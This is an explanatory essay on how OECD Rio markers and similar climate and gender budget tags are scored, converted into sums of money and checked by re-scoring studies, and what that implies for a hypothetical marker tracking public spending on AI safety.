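# Budget markers for climate and gender spending as models for tagging public spending on AI safety

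## Why budget lines do not show spending on AI safety

A budget marker is a label that a funder attaches to an activity it pays for, to show whether the activity serves a given policy aim, usually climate protection or gender equality. Money for either aim can turn up in spending on roads, schools, farming or research, so no single ministry's total includes all of it. Aid agencies were early users of markers. In 1997 a working party of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) approved four, one of them for the environment. Markers for the UN conventions on climate, biodiversity and desertification followed from 1999–2000, according to the OECD's handbook *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026). The European Union and a number of national governments have since built their own versions.

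Public spending meant to reduce harm from AI systems poses the same accounting problem. The "safety marker" discussed below is a hypothetical budget marker for this spending, used here for analysis. No government runs such a scheme.

A single research grant can pay for making AI both more powerful and more trustworthy, as the European project TrustLLM shows. TrustLLM is a project to build large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, for the Germanic languages. AI Sweden's *TrustLLM* page says it runs from November 2023 to October 2026, and Miðeind, an Icelandic company that takes part, gives the total funding as seven million euros. The project's goal, according to the EU's public database of research projects, CORDIS, is "the most powerful and trustworthy LLMs in Europe". CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe*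 lists outputs that include code for training models on European supercomputers, a process for testing generated text for reliability and accuracy, a dataset for measuring bias against minority groups, and software that runs such tests automatically. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* records that by April 2025 the partners had trained a model with 7.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that outperformed Meta's older Llama-2 7B. They had also built EuroEval, a platform that standardises evaluation across seven tasks and eight languages.

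CORDIS files the whole project under the main programme "Digital, Industry and Space" and, within that, under "Artificial Intelligence and Robotics". The Council of the European Union's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2025) gives the budget line named after the main programme about €1.2 billion in new commitments for 2026. Seven million euros is roughly 0.6 percent of that. The line has no figure for spending on testing AI systems, and the grant's narrower heading doesn't isolate it either, because it covers AI and robotics of every kind. Part of the difficulty is defining which tests to count, since a test of Icelandic fluency is ordinary quality control and a test for bias may not be. But even with a perfect definition, the budget would have no separate entry for this spending.

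Governments are putting more money into AI, and people are debating how much of it should go to safety without adequate data on how much already does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the United States invested about $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. That total does not separate spending on making systems safer from capability spending, meaning public money meant to make AI more powerful, cheaper or more widely used. Advocates such as Americans for Responsible Innovation want the federal government to fund research on AI assurance (ways of checking that a system behaves as it should), arguing that the market underprovides it and philanthropy is too small to fill the gap. Others want fixed minimums. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,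 to reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety research. A minimum share, whether of computing power or of public budgets, can be checked only after deciding what counts towards it.

### What a budget line records

A budget line is a numbered entry in a budget that sets how much an authority may spend, or promise to spend, under one heading. TrustLLM's main programme heading matches line 01 02 02 40, in the European Commission's section of the EU budget. The first pair of digits stands for research and innovation, the second for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and the third for the part of it that deals with global challenges and industrial competitiveness. The last pair identifies the cluster. From the number, an auditor can tell who is responsible for the money and which field it supports.

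Most budgets classify spending in similar ways. The IMF (2008) holds that a sound system needs, at a minimum, to classify revenues and to classify expenditure in three ways: administrative (which body spends), economic (wages, goods, transfers and so on) and functional (the area of government, such as health or defence). PEFA's *PI-4. Budget classification*, part of an international framework for assessing how governments manage public money, points to a recognised standard for the economic and functional classifications but notes that there is no international standard for classification by programme.

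Each of these schemes records every euro in only one place, which makes the totals add up and lets a legislature hold somebody to account for an overspend. As a result, the schemes do not show a second aim of the same spending. If the Commission entered TrustLLM once as digital research and again as AI safety, its seven million euros would be counted as fourteen.

Spending on a single aim can also be spread across several budget lines. TrustLLM's plan relies on European supercomputers, and the joint undertaking that procures them has its own budget line, 01 02 02 41, with €128 million in commitments for 2026. Part of the cost of building or testing a model can therefore fall under a different line from the project's grant.

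Even spending on AI in general is hard to find in budget lines. To estimate public funding for AI research, the OECD working paper *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects* had to search 13 funding databases, from eight countries and the EU, for a list of key terms. In American procurement data, Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* found just 13 industry codes in use for federal AI contracts. The most common code for obligated funds covers professional, scientific and technical services, which could include both a contract to evaluate a dangerous model and one to automate paperwork.

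### A line, a category or a marker

The most direct remedy is to give AI safety its own budget line. The money is then easy to find, and a legislature can vote on it directly. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has run dedicated programmes, such as Safe-Learning Enabled Systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, an analysis of NSF grants from fiscal years 2018 to 2022, estimated that such programmes received around $20 million a year, or about 2.5 percent of the nearly $800 million a year for AI research as a whole.

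To see what the dedicated programmes left out, the analysts drew a random sample of 500 grants and sorted them by hand from their titles and abstracts. They estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the AI money in NSF's computing directorate went to projects mainly about interpretability (understanding why a model produces its outputs), robustness, fairness or privacy. Including projects with at least a partial focus on these raised the estimate to about 18 percent. The figures are old, some definitions of safety exclude fairness and privacy, and the analysts stress that the sorting relied heavily on judgement. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the dedicated programmes held between a sixth and a quarter of the money for projects mainly about trustworthy AI. Projects with only a partial focus can look much like TrustLLM. The analysts give the example of a method that performs better on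 a benchmark and is also easier to interpret, which they would sort under capabilities first and interpretability second.

A government can instead add a category to an existing classification. Aid statistics have one for "general environment protection", with six subdivisions. Donors may split a single activity across as many as ten sector codes, and the shares must sum to 100 percent so that no money is counted twice. But the sector of a water project that also protects a wetland is water, so the environment category may miss it. According to the OECD handbook, sector codes alone cannot track environmental aid because activities in any sector can pursue environmental aims. The IMF also warns that adding more classifications can lead to unreliable information.

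*Climate change public budget tagging* argues that current tagging methods require expensive one-off investigations of how each expenditure relates to climate, and that governments would do better to tie their climate definitions to established statistical standards. This seems right for climate, or at least cheaper in the long run. It would be harder to do for AI safety, because the standard functional classification has no heading for AI.

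A marker adds a label to a project without changing its budget line or sector code. TrustLLM could stay under "Digital, Industry and Space" and carry safety, gender and climate markers at the same time. Because a project can carry several markers, the totals for different markers overlap. To calculate total climate aid, the OECD's statisticians add spending on projects marked for adapting to climate change to spending on those marked for limiting it, then subtract spending on projects that carry both markers.

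### From a label to a sum

In aid statistics, a marker's score is 2 if the aim is a principal reason for the activity, 1 if it is significant but not the main reason, and 0 if the activity does not target it. An official reading the TrustLLM file might give the project a 1 for safety, reasoning that trustworthiness shaped it but that the EU would have paid for a European language model anyway.

To turn a score into an amount of money, many governments use a coefficient, the percentage of an activity's budget that they count towards the aim. The OECD's *Green Budget Tagging* sets out several scales. The EU counts 0, 40 or 100 percent of an item, so if TrustLLM received the middle score, €2.8 million of its €7 million budget would count towards a safety total. On Ghana's scale of 20, 50 and 100 percent, the middle score would give €3.5 million. Ireland tags an item in full or leaves it out,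 so it would count either €7 million or nothing. These figures are illustrations, and none of them measures what the partners spent on testing. A coefficient is a conventional substitute for a cost account when nobody has time to draw one up, though some countries do cost the relevant part of an item directly.

Bangladesh uses a more demanding method. Its officials take the share of an expenditure that is relevant to climate change and subtract the share that would be spent even without climate change. Seed production and storage counts as 100 percent relevant, but 40 percent of the spending would happen anyway, which leaves a weight of 60 percent. The same subtraction for AI would remove the testing that any competent developer does before release, but someone would have to guess how much of the spending that is.

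Once there are totals, politicians can set spending targets, which are commitments that a set share of a budget will count towards an aim. For example, a government might pledge that a tenth of its AI research money will be safety spending. Targets give people a reason to overtag, which means giving an activity a higher score or coefficient than its documents or effects justify. In the OECD handbook, greening a school's roof during a renovation is an example of a measure too small to count, so a donor who scored that renovation 1 for the environment would be overtagging it.

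Much then depends on who does the scoring. Under self-assessment, the body that runs or funds an activity also scores it, as when an aid agency marks its own projects. The alternative is a central team. The OECD reports that in France a small group from the ecology and finance ministries tags the relevant budget lines, which makes the results more consistent.

### Stated purpose and expected effect

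Two markers with the same name can measure different things. The OECD's markers are purpose-based, so officials score a project on the objective stated in its documents and do not count beneficial side effects. The handbook compares two health projects. One is designed to help a health system cope with the additional water- and insect-borne disease caused by climate change, and it qualifies for the marker on adapting to climate change. The other improves treatment of the same diseases without referring to climate change, so it does not qualify, even though the clinics might look identical.

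France sorts spending by its expected impact on the environment, whereas the OECD scores it by its explicit aim. One French grade covers items with no explicit environmental aim but an indirect benefit, which would score 0 under the OECD's rule. Another covers items that harm the environment.

A purpose marker would be easy to apply to TrustLLM, because trustworthiness is in its name and its main objective. To apply an effect marker, officials would have to judge whether the bias dataset and the test platform make anyone safer, and whether a more capable open model adds risks of its own. The platform probably helps developers both to find faults and to build stronger models. Purpose is much easier to score than effect because the evidence is in the file at the time of the decision, but it is also easier to fake because the applicant writes the file.

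### Money promised and money paid

The spending figure for a given year also depends on whether officials count money when it is committed or when it is paid. In the EU budget, commitments are the total contractual obligations the EU may take on in a year, and payments are the money it pays out that year to honour current and earlier commitments. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the agreement on the 2026 EU annual budget* uses the example of a bridge. The full amount the EU agrees to contribute is a commitment, and the bills it settles as the work proceeds are payments.

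Commitments and payments on a research line can move in opposite directions. For "Digital, Industry and Space", the Council of the European Union lists commitments of €1,222 million in 2025 and €1,205 million in 2026, a fall of a little over 1 percent. Payments on the same line rise from €698 million to €1,273 million, or 82 percent. If safety projects made up a constant share of the line, safety spending could truthfully be reported as either nearly doubling or falling slightly. The choice of measure makes an even larger difference in American figures. Brookings puts the funds obligated under federal AI contracts in its 2026 data at $7.2 billion and the potential value of the same awards at $91.8 billion, almost thirteen times as much.

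Commitments are the natural base for a purpose marker, because the funder sets the purpose and the amount at about the same time. But they don't show how the money was later spent. If a project drops its evaluation work in the second year, the committed sum still counts as safety spending unless someone revises the tag. Officials can tag money after it has been spent, which the OECD considers a more accurate picture of how a government used its budget, but most countries that tag green spending do so at the planning stage. According to the World Bank's *Measure to manage*, very few track and report what they actually spent on the items they tagged as climate-relevant.

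## How the OECD's Rio markers are scored

The Rio markers are named after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which led to the three UN conventions the markers are based on. Developed countries that joined the conventions promised to help developing countries carry them out, and the markers began as a way to show how far donors' aid pursued the conventions' aims.

The scoring method is slightly older than the Rio markers. The OECD's *Assessing the policy objectives of development co-operation activities* (2020), a review of the whole system, lists four markers from 1997, covering the environment, gender equality, democratic governance and poverty reduction. These already used the scores 2, 1 and 0. The OECD first collected Rio marker data through separate surveys, then brought the markers into regular reporting in 2004 for a three-year trial and made them permanent in 2008. At that point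 a single climate marker mainly covered mitigation, which means limiting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air, though some projects for adapting to climate change also qualified. Adaptation got its own marker in 2009.

Two markers once had more than the usual three scores. The desertification marker had a score of 3 for projects that also supported an official action programme, but donors seldom used that score. A marker for maternal and child health started in 2012 with five scores, for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of a project's money. Donors adopted the marker unevenly, and from 2017 the OECD's working party returned it to the usual scale and converted the old data.

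By 2018 there were twelve active markers, and some members worried about the work involved. The working party made the two newest markers voluntary and agreed to add no more until the review was complete. A proposal for an AI safety marker would probably raise the same worry.

### Who scores, and which money

More than 150 providers of development finance, including governments, international institutions and private foundations, send data each year to the Creditor Reporting System, the OECD's project-level database. Scoring projects with the Rio markers is compulsory only for members of the Development Assistance Committee, the OECD's group of donors (32 members in 2024). They must score their official aid and their "private sector instruments", such as loans to companies, guarantees and equity stakes. They may also score other official finance, whose terms are not generous enough to count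 as aid.

The OECD handbook excludes general budget support, debt relief (except debt swaps), administrative costs, the cost of hosting refugees in the donor country, development awareness campaigns, and the estimated cost of teaching foreign students from the Rio markers. Budget support goes into a government's general funds, so an official has no single project to score. The older environment marker formally covers everything except administrative costs. The 2020 review found that the rules give no reason for the difference, and the OECD's own charts use the narrower coverage for every marker.

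Donors don't score their core contributions to international institutions, because several donors might then give the same institution different scores, according to the OECD's *Revised instructions for reporting on the climate Rio markers* (2015). The institutions report on what they pay out instead. Development banks mostly use another method, which counts only the part of a project that serves the climate. In an example from the OECD's *Increasing transparency between climate and development finance* (2024), the World Bank counted $4.9 million of a $61.2 million transport project in India.

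### Three scores and a blank

The formal rules are in the OECD's *Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System (CRS)* (2023), which set out the scoring as a decision tree with three questions:

1. What objectives does the project document state?
2. Does any of them meet the marker's eligibility criteria? If not, the score is 0.
3. Would the donor have undertaken the activity, or designed it that way, without this objective? If not, the objective is principal and the score is 2. If so, it is significant and the score is 1.

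An official who has not examined a project against the marker should leave the field blank, because a 0 means that someone has examined the project and found that it does not target the marker's objective. If statisticians counted blanks as zeros, a donor that had never screened its projects would look the same as one that had screened them all and found none that targeted the objective.

The official scores a project using the written material on which the donor agreed to pay, usually the project document or a funding proposal. The first question is easy to answer from this material. The third is hard because the official has to infer what the donor would have done otherwise from the stated motive for funding the project.

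The wording of the third question has also changed. In the 2023 directives, an objective is principal if the donor would not have funded the activity "(or designed that way)" without it. The 2026 handbook drops the words in brackets and lists it as a sign of a merely *significant* objective if the activity would have been designed differently without it. A project that would have gone ahead in another form could therefore score 2 under the directives and 1 under the handbook. TrustLLM is probably such a project, since the partners would have planned different work without the aim of trustworthiness.

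The mitigation marker has a further definition of its own. A project scores 2 if it "directly and explicitly aims" to meet at least one of four criteria:

- limiting emissions;
- protecting or enhancing forests and other stores of greenhouse gases;
- building climate concerns into a country's development plans;
- helping a country meet its obligations under the climate convention and the Paris Agreement.

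A solar plant could easily pass this test even if the donor would have built it for the electricity alone. Under the general test, such a plant would score 1.

Most climate aid has the middle score, 1, so the boundary that matters for most of this money is the one between 1 and 0. According to the OECD's *Official development assistance for climate in 2022* (2024), climate was a principal objective for 40 percent of climate-related aid in 2021–22 and a significant one for 60 percent. By value, climate was a principal objective for more than two thirds of aid that served only mitigation, but for less than 30 percent of aid that served only adaptation.

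### What does not count

To score 1, a project should have the objective built into its aims, its work and its monitoring. The OECD encourages donors to include indicators that track the results but does not strictly require them. It also describes four situations in which a project is more likely to deserve a 0:

- **Avoiding harm from the project itself.** The environmental aim goes no further than applying a safeguard or reducing the damage that the project would cause.
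- **Obeying local law.** The project respects environmental laws and regulations but has no explicit environmental objective, no specific mention of one in its documents, and no indicators or monitoring for it.
- **Common-sense technology and practice.** The project uses methods that a sensible builder or manager would choose anyway, such as efficient lighting or a new building suited to the local climate.
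- **Very limited or superficial measures.** The environmental part is tiny compared with the whole project, like the green roof on the renovated school, or amounts to a vague declaration of intent.

The 2023 directives are firmer on two of these points. They state that avoiding negative impact "is not a sufficient criterion" and that officials should mark extremely limited or superficial efforts as not targeted.

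All four exclusions separate a deliberate contribution from ordinary good conduct. Without them, almost any competently run project could claim an environmental aim. The exclusions would be harder to apply to AI. If an AI safety marker copied the first one, a project whose only safety work was making its own model fit for release would score 0, though its developers might well call that work AI safety.

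Some projects score 2 automatically, without going through the questions. For example, any project that a donor files solely under the biodiversity sector code scores 2 on the biodiversity marker. This saves time when the code and the marker mean the same thing. But the 2020 review found that the governance marker had so many automatic links to sector codes that they blurred the difference between a sector and an aim that cuts across sectors.

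### The test for adaptation

Adaptation needs more careful scoring than mitigation because almost any development project can make people less vulnerable to something. A project qualifies for the adaptation marker only if its documents state an adaptation objective and it contains specific measures to achieve it. The OECD also recommends a three-step test, particularly for a score of 2:

1. The documents set out the climate risks and vulnerabilities in the area, using sound evidence. The evidence can come from existing reports or from a study made for the project.
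2. They state how the project intends to deal with those risks.
3. They show a clear and direct link between the risks and the project's activities.

The working party took the test from the development banks in 2015 as a "best practice", not a rule, so a donor can skip the steps and still report a score of 2. Applying the test can rule out projects that look convincing. The 2023 directives give the example of a water supply project in a region where a risk assessment shows that climate change does not affect the supply. Better pipes would help the residents, but the project should not get the adaptation marker.

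The OECD's two health projects, one designed around climate change and one not, also illustrate the decision tree. An official answers the first question by finding in the first project's document the aim of coping with climate-related disease. That aim matches the definition of adaptation, so the project passes the second question if it also includes specific measures, such as malaria control in districts where a warmer climate threatens to spread the disease.

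The answer to the third question depends on why the donor paid. If the donor would have supported the health system anyway and adjusted the plans to deal with the new climate risk, the score is 1. The directives suggest the same score for malaria control of this kind. If the donor created the programme because of that risk, the score is 2, and the official should be able to point to all three steps of the adaptation test in the file.

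The documents for the second project do not mention climate change, so the official stops at the second question and enters a 0. Adding a sentence about global warming to the introduction should not change the score, because it would be a vague declaration. But suppose the donor commissions a study of how climate change will spread malaria locally, states that it intends to respond, and links the malaria work it had already planned to the findings. The project could then plausibly score 1, although the clinics would do nothing differently. The official would have to judge whether the new text gives a real reason for the work or was added to earn the score.

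### Guidance by sector

The OECD gives officials an "indicative table" to leave less room for interpretation. For each sector of aid, the table lists the likely scores, most likely first, explains the reasoning and gives examples. The climate section developed from internal guidance that the German development ministry had written with its aid agencies. Members approved the current climate section in 2024 and the desertification section in 2025, and the OECD expected approval of the biodiversity section in 2026.

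In the 2023 version of the table, the suggested scores for the health sector are 0 or 1 for mitigation and 0, 1 or 2 for adaptation. Solar panels that heat a hospital's water can receive a 1 for mitigation, but the range leaves out a 2, the score for a project whose main purpose is to cut emissions. A donor may choose a score outside the suggested range if the project meets the marker's definition and criteria.

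The table also bases some scores on expected effects, although the markers are supposed to score purposes. For waste projects, the mitigation score depends on what happens to the methane: 2 if the plant captures and uses the gas, 1 if it only burns the gas off, and 0 if it lets the gas escape. The 2015 draft of the table gave ordinary road building a 0 for mitigation even where a new road shortened journeys, since new roads generate more traffic. The current guidance is not to score the most carbon-intensive activities, such as fossil fuel power generation, for mitigation, even when they are part of a project to reduce emissions. These exceptions seem sensible, because scoring by stated purpose alone would let some implausible projects count as mitigation, but they require somebody to know in advance which activities work.

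The suggested score for an activity can change from one version of the guidance to the next. For adding climate education to school curricula, it rose from 1 in the 2015 draft to 2 in the 2023 directives. For monitoring drinking water in areas affected by heat, floods and rising seas, it fell from 2 to a likely 1, although a 2 is still possible if adaptation is the main objective.

### Checking the scores

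After donors submit their data, the OECD's statisticians use each project's title and long description to check it, both manually and with automated tools. The OECD also trains and runs AI models on these texts to help with the checks. If the text shows no clear connection to an environmental objective, the statisticians flag the project and ask the donor to revise the entry. Donors can add a link to fuller documents, and the OECD asks them to be especially explicit about large projects and those with a score of 2.

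Other checks compare one field with another. A project that scores 1 or 2 for mitigation, biodiversity or desertification must also score at least 1 on the general environment marker. Adaptation is an exception, because raising a port's walls to protect it from sea-level rise may do nothing for the environment. The OECD also checks whether the markers fit the UN Sustainable Development Goals that the donor selected for the project, but it doesn't require an exact match.

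These checks can find a score that the description doesn't support. They are much weaker at catching a misleading description, because the donor supplies both the score and the description. To catch one, someone would have to read the project documents or visit the project.

### Counting a project once

As a formula, the OECD's correction for projects with both climate markers is:

climate total = adaptation total + mitigation total − projects with both markers

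The table below applies it to three real entries that the OECD uses as examples. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Project | Mitigation score | Adaptation score | Mitigation total | Adaptation total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural development around hill lakes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6.699 |
| Indonesia infrastructure programme | 1 | 1 | 6.978 | 6.978 |
| Tanzania energy sector reform | 2 | 1 | 19.943 | 19.943 |
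| Sum | | | 26.921 | 33.620 |

Adding the two totals gives $60.541 million, nearly twice what the donors committed. The Indonesian and Tanzanian projects carry both markers, so the statisticians subtract their combined $26.921 million once. That leaves $33.620 million, the total value of the three projects.

The OECD uses the higher of a project's two marker scores as its combined climate score. The Tanzanian project therefore counts as principal, and the Indonesian one as significant. Donors may score a project 2 on both markers only with a clear justification, because this implies that the project needed both objectives to go ahead.

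The correction is large for climate aid as a whole, which averaged nearly $50 billion a year in 2021–22. The OECD reports that 34 percent addressed only adaptation, 37 percent only mitigation and 29 percent both. If these are shares of the money, the adaptation marker covered about $31.5 billion a year and the mitigation marker about $33 billion. Adding the two without the correction would overstate climate aid by about $14.5 billion a year. Overlap with other aims can be even greater, as 91 percent of biodiversity aid also had a climate objective.

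The formula prevents double counting but does not separate the climate-related part of a project from the rest. All $19.943 million of the Tanzanian programme counts as climate-related, regardless of how much was spent on ordinary management of the power sector. The OECD therefore describes the markers as "descriptive rather than strictly quantitative" and treats the sum of principal and significant projects as an upper bound. Most donors still use the scores as a starting point when they report climate finance to the UN, usually after reducing the amounts for projects with a score of 1.

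## From Rio marker scores to sums of money, and what re-scoring found

A Rio marker gives a project a score, but governments that report climate finance to the UN climate convention need an amount of money. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied to Climate Change Rio* (2024), which covers money from 2021–22, reports how 30 of the 32 members of the OECD's donor committee said they calculate that amount. Twenty mainly multiply each project's budget by a fixed coefficient for its score. Six start from the markers but usually decide project by project what share of the budget to count. The other four, including the United States, don't use the markers for this purpose.

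For a donor with fixed coefficients, the calculation is:

climate finance = (coefficient for score 2 × money with score 2) + (coefficient for score 1 × money with score 1)

All of these donors count 100 percent of a project with a score of 2, except Switzerland, which counts 85 percent. With no common rule for a score of 1, each donor picks its own coefficient. Most choose between 30 and 50 percent, while Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia count the whole project.

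According to Donor Tracker, a website that follows aid spending, aid with a climate marker came to $47.6 billion in 2024. Climate was a principal objective for $18.3 billion of this, and the other $29.3 billion had a score of 1. The table shows the effect of applying several donors' coefficients to these same projects.

| Donor whose rule applies | Share counted, score 2 | Share counted, score 1 | Total, $ billion |
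|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 100% | 30% | 27.1 |
| Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | 100% | 40% | 30.0 |
| Switzerland | 85% | 50% | 30.2 |
| Germany, Japan | 100% | 50% | 33.0 |
| Czechia, Poland | 100% | 100% | 47.6 |

Poland's rule gives a total 76 percent higher than Canada's for the same projects and scores. The 2024 figures are preliminary because Germany's data were incomplete. The calculation also leaves out some special rules, such as the 100 percent coefficient Germany lists for projects that carry both climate markers.

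The coefficient also affects how much each kind of overtagging adds to a country's total. If an official raises a $10 million project's score from 0 to 1, Canada's total grows by $3 million and Poland's by $10 million. Raising the score from 1 to 2 adds another $7 million in Canada and nothing in Poland.

Donors also apply their coefficients to different amounts. Twelve use the amounts they paid out, six use the amounts they committed, seven use something else, most often a mixture, and five did not say. Two donors with the same coefficient may therefore report figures that aren't comparable.

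### Where the coefficients come from

A coefficient of 40 percent gives the right total if it matches the average share of money that a donor's score-1 projects spend on climate, even if it is wrong for every single project. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, a study of how donors report, found that officials asked why their countries had chosen their coefficients commonly answered that the figure was "a reasonable approximation" or "in line with other donors". Countries rarely change their coefficients, although the average climate content of their projects probably shifts over time.

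Donors that estimate the share for each project offer some evidence of the average. France's development agency most often arrives at 22 or 23 percent for projects with a score of 1. Finland's most common figures are 10 percent for mitigation and 20 percent for adaptation. The Netherlands normally counts 40 percent, but when it looked separately at a few large programmes with a score of 1, it chose shares between 1 and 27 percent. These figures are either most common values or hand-picked cases, so they don't establish an average, but they suggest that fixed coefficients of 40 or 50 percent are rather high. Applying the French agency's most common shares to the whole $47.6 billion would give about $22–24 billion, less than under any rule in the table.

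The French agency also works in the reverse order, first estimating the share of a project's money that serves the climate and then deriving the score from it. A share of 5 to just under 50 percent scores 1, and 50 percent or more scores 2. Under the OECD's rules, a 2 should instead mean that the project would not have gone ahead without the climate objective. A railway could easily score 2 under the French method without meeting that condition.

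The United Kingdom goes further and assesses the components of each programme. Development Initiatives describes a British project on urban poverty in Bangladesh with five components, two of which count in full as climate finance and three not at all. As a result, 48 percent of the project's spending in 2022 counted as climate finance. Officials in countries that work this way strongly believe it is the better method, and it is surely more accurate for a single project.

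It is also a lot more work. One official told the researchers that just thinking about the extra effort made them feel "tired". Outsiders may find the results harder to check if a donor doesn't publish the share it used. France gave a score of 1 to a loan for a bus system in Dar es Salaam but appears to have reported the loan in full. Japan previously described its method as case by case while counting all its climate loans at 100 percent. A fixed coefficient is crude, but anyone with the scores and the budgets can repeat the calculation. It may also discourage donors from marking projects with a trivial climate component, since they would have to count at least 30 percent of each one.

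### Re-scoring from public descriptions

Even a well-chosen coefficient gives a wrong total if the scores are wrong. Researchers have checked the scores by re-scoring projects, usually from the titles and short descriptions in the OECD's database or in one built from similar records.

In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010) examined 636,962 aid activities by 21 donors from 1995 to 2008. They built their own list of climate-related projects by searching the descriptions for keywords and reading the matches by hand. They then reconsidered 8,854 projects that donors had marked as climate-related but that were missing from this list. They alone judged the scores, and counted one as an error only if the description clearly showed no link to mitigation or adaptation. This test was lenient because the climate marker at the time was meant mainly for mitigation.

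Donors had marked 10,414 of the activities. By the lenient standard, 31 percent of these marks were clearly wrong and 41 percent were right. For the other 28 percent, the descriptions had too little detail to tell. The marked projects included tobacco control (New Zealand), earthquake safety (Switzerland) and a "love movie festival" (Belgium).

The OECD answered this study in 2010. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, summarise its objections:

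- Keywords cannot capture every kind of climate project.
- Public descriptions are sometimes extremely short, and donors may have had more information.
- Counting projects treats a grant of a few thousand dollars like a loan of more than $100 million.
- Reporting was voluntary before 2007, so the older data prove little.

The objection about keywords seems to lose some force because Michaelowa and Michaelowa rechecked the mismatches by hand. The other objections were fair, and Weikmans and colleagues designed their study to address most of them. They read the titles and descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked for adaptation in 2012, when scoring was compulsory, instead of searching for keywords. They counted money as well as projects. A project passed if its text contained a clear adaptation component, and even an allusion to building resilience was enough.

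Of the 5,200 projects, 3,444 (66 percent) did not explicitly target adaptation, and another 439 had too little text to judge. Donors had given 3,807 projects a score of 1, but re-scoring confirmed only about one in nine of these scores. Scores of 2 were much more reliable, although more than a third were still questionable. The projects that failed re-scoring included a contribution to a World Trade Organization trust fund and the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue.

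The result was worse when measured in money, with the researchers accepting $2.35 billion, or 23 percent, of the $10.1 billion that donors had marked for adaptation. They considered eight of the ten largest projects overtagged. Every donor except Canada had overtagged more than half of its projects. The United States was not in the data because it had reported no markers that year. An earlier study for Germanwatch, an environmental organisation, had checked adaptation projects from 2010 by keyword and by hand and rejected 65 percent of them.

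Weikmans and colleagues acknowledge the objection about thin descriptions but point out that the OECD requires the activity documentation to state the adaptation objective explicitly. They argue that a project with too little text could therefore count as a 0. This doesn't quite follow, because the researchers saw only a short summary of the documentation. Their result shows that the public data cannot support most of the scores, but not how many scores the full documentation could support. They also had the resources for only one round of scoring, so they could not check it against a second.

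### Re-scoring from fuller project files

In 2021 the aid organisation CARE published a smaller check, by Schramek and Harmeling, that bears on this objection. Its experts had more detailed information on each project than the OECD's database contains. Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) used CARE's results in *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting* to find out how much the thin descriptions matter.

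Borst and colleagues trained a language model to imitate the scores that Weikmans and colleagues had assigned. They counted a project as overtagged if the model gave it a lower score than the donor had. When they ran the model on CARE's projects, using only the short descriptions, it flagged 54.1 percent as overtagged, while CARE's experts had flagged 21.8 percent. The sample is small, with 117 projects according to the paper, although the percentages fit 133 records.

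The rate for the same projects fell by three fifths when the judges had better information. Some of that drop may reflect the model's own mistakes or a more lenient standard at CARE, but the thin descriptions probably account for a large part of the error rates in the older studies. About a fifth of the projects still failed when experts had the fuller information.

Borst and colleagues then applied the model to 46,280 projects that the five largest donors had marked for adaptation between 2010 and 2019. It flagged 75 percent. To estimate what CARE's experts would have found, the researchers used Bayes' theorem:

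P(C) = P(W) × P(C|W) / P(W|C)

Here W means that the model flags a project, and C means that CARE's experts would call it overtagged. P(C|W) is the chance that the experts agree with a flag, and P(W|C) is the chance that the model flags a project the experts would call overtagged. Both come from the CARE sample, and their ratio is about 0.43. Multiplying 75 percent by 0.43 gives about 32 percent. The sample is small, so the 95 percent credible interval is wide, from 20 to 48 percent.

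This is probably the best available estimate of how often large donors overtagged adaptation projects in the 2010s, but it depends on the ratio from CARE's sample holding for tens of thousands of other projects. In tests, the model also recognised only 56 percent of the projects that Weikmans and colleagues had scored 1, the score that matters most.

The model also agreed with donors more often when the descriptions were longer. Japan's descriptions had a median length of 78 characters, against 315 for the other four donors, so some of its apparent overtagging may just result from short descriptions. Anyone who re-scored AI grants from public abstracts to check a safety marker would face the same problem.

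### Re-scoring by machine with a stricter definition

Toetzke, Egli and Stünzi trained another language model, ClimateFinanceBERT, on 1,500 climate projects to sort descriptions into categories such as solar energy or energy efficiency, rather than to imitate Rio scores. They ran it on 2.7 million descriptions of aid projects from 2000 to 2019. In Climate Change AI's *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022), Toetzke reports that it identified about 80,000 climate projects worth $80 billion. For 2016–2019, its estimate was about 64 percent below the official assessments.

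The 64 percent figure reflects a narrower definition of climate aid as well as any scoring errors, so it is not an error rate. The researchers counted only projects with a *primary* focus on mitigation or adaptation, which should exclude most projects with a score of 1. If these made up about 60 percent of climate aid, as they did in 2021–22, a strict count would be far below the official total even if every score were correct. The researchers present the flexible definition as an advantage, since a user can add or remove categories and see how the total changes. They also found substantial underreporting as well as overreporting, and they recommend using the model to double-check scores, with experts reviewing the cases it flags.

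ClimateFinanceBERT is more informative when it compares donors. It rated France and Japan as far less reliable than the rest. Development Initiatives checked how often donors' scores match those the OECD suggests for each sector, and found that the same two countries deviated most among the 15 largest providers. Short project descriptions cannot explain this second finding, because the check uses sector codes instead of text. Some deviations are justified, such as the score for a French loan to restructure Georgia's energy sector, which was filed under government and civil society. Japan's high scores are harder to defend, because more than 70 percent of the Japanese projects with a higher mitigation score than the OECD suggests were in non-renewable energy.

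Oxfam publishes critical accounts of climate finance, including the *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025). An Oxfam estimate quoted in RESET's *Machine Learning Model to Identify and Classify Global Climate Finance Flows* puts the overstatement of climate finance at up to 225 percent. This figure is not directly comparable with the re-scoring results because it also reflects how donors often report loans at face value, even though borrowers have to repay them. A loan for a solar plant can have a correct score and still add to Oxfam's figure.

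### Motive or error

Researchers have offered four main explanations for scores that appear wrong: project texts with too little detail, vague definitions, hurried or untrained staff, and political pressure to show more climate aid. The first makes correct scores look wrong. The other three would cause actual errors, and each leaves different evidence.

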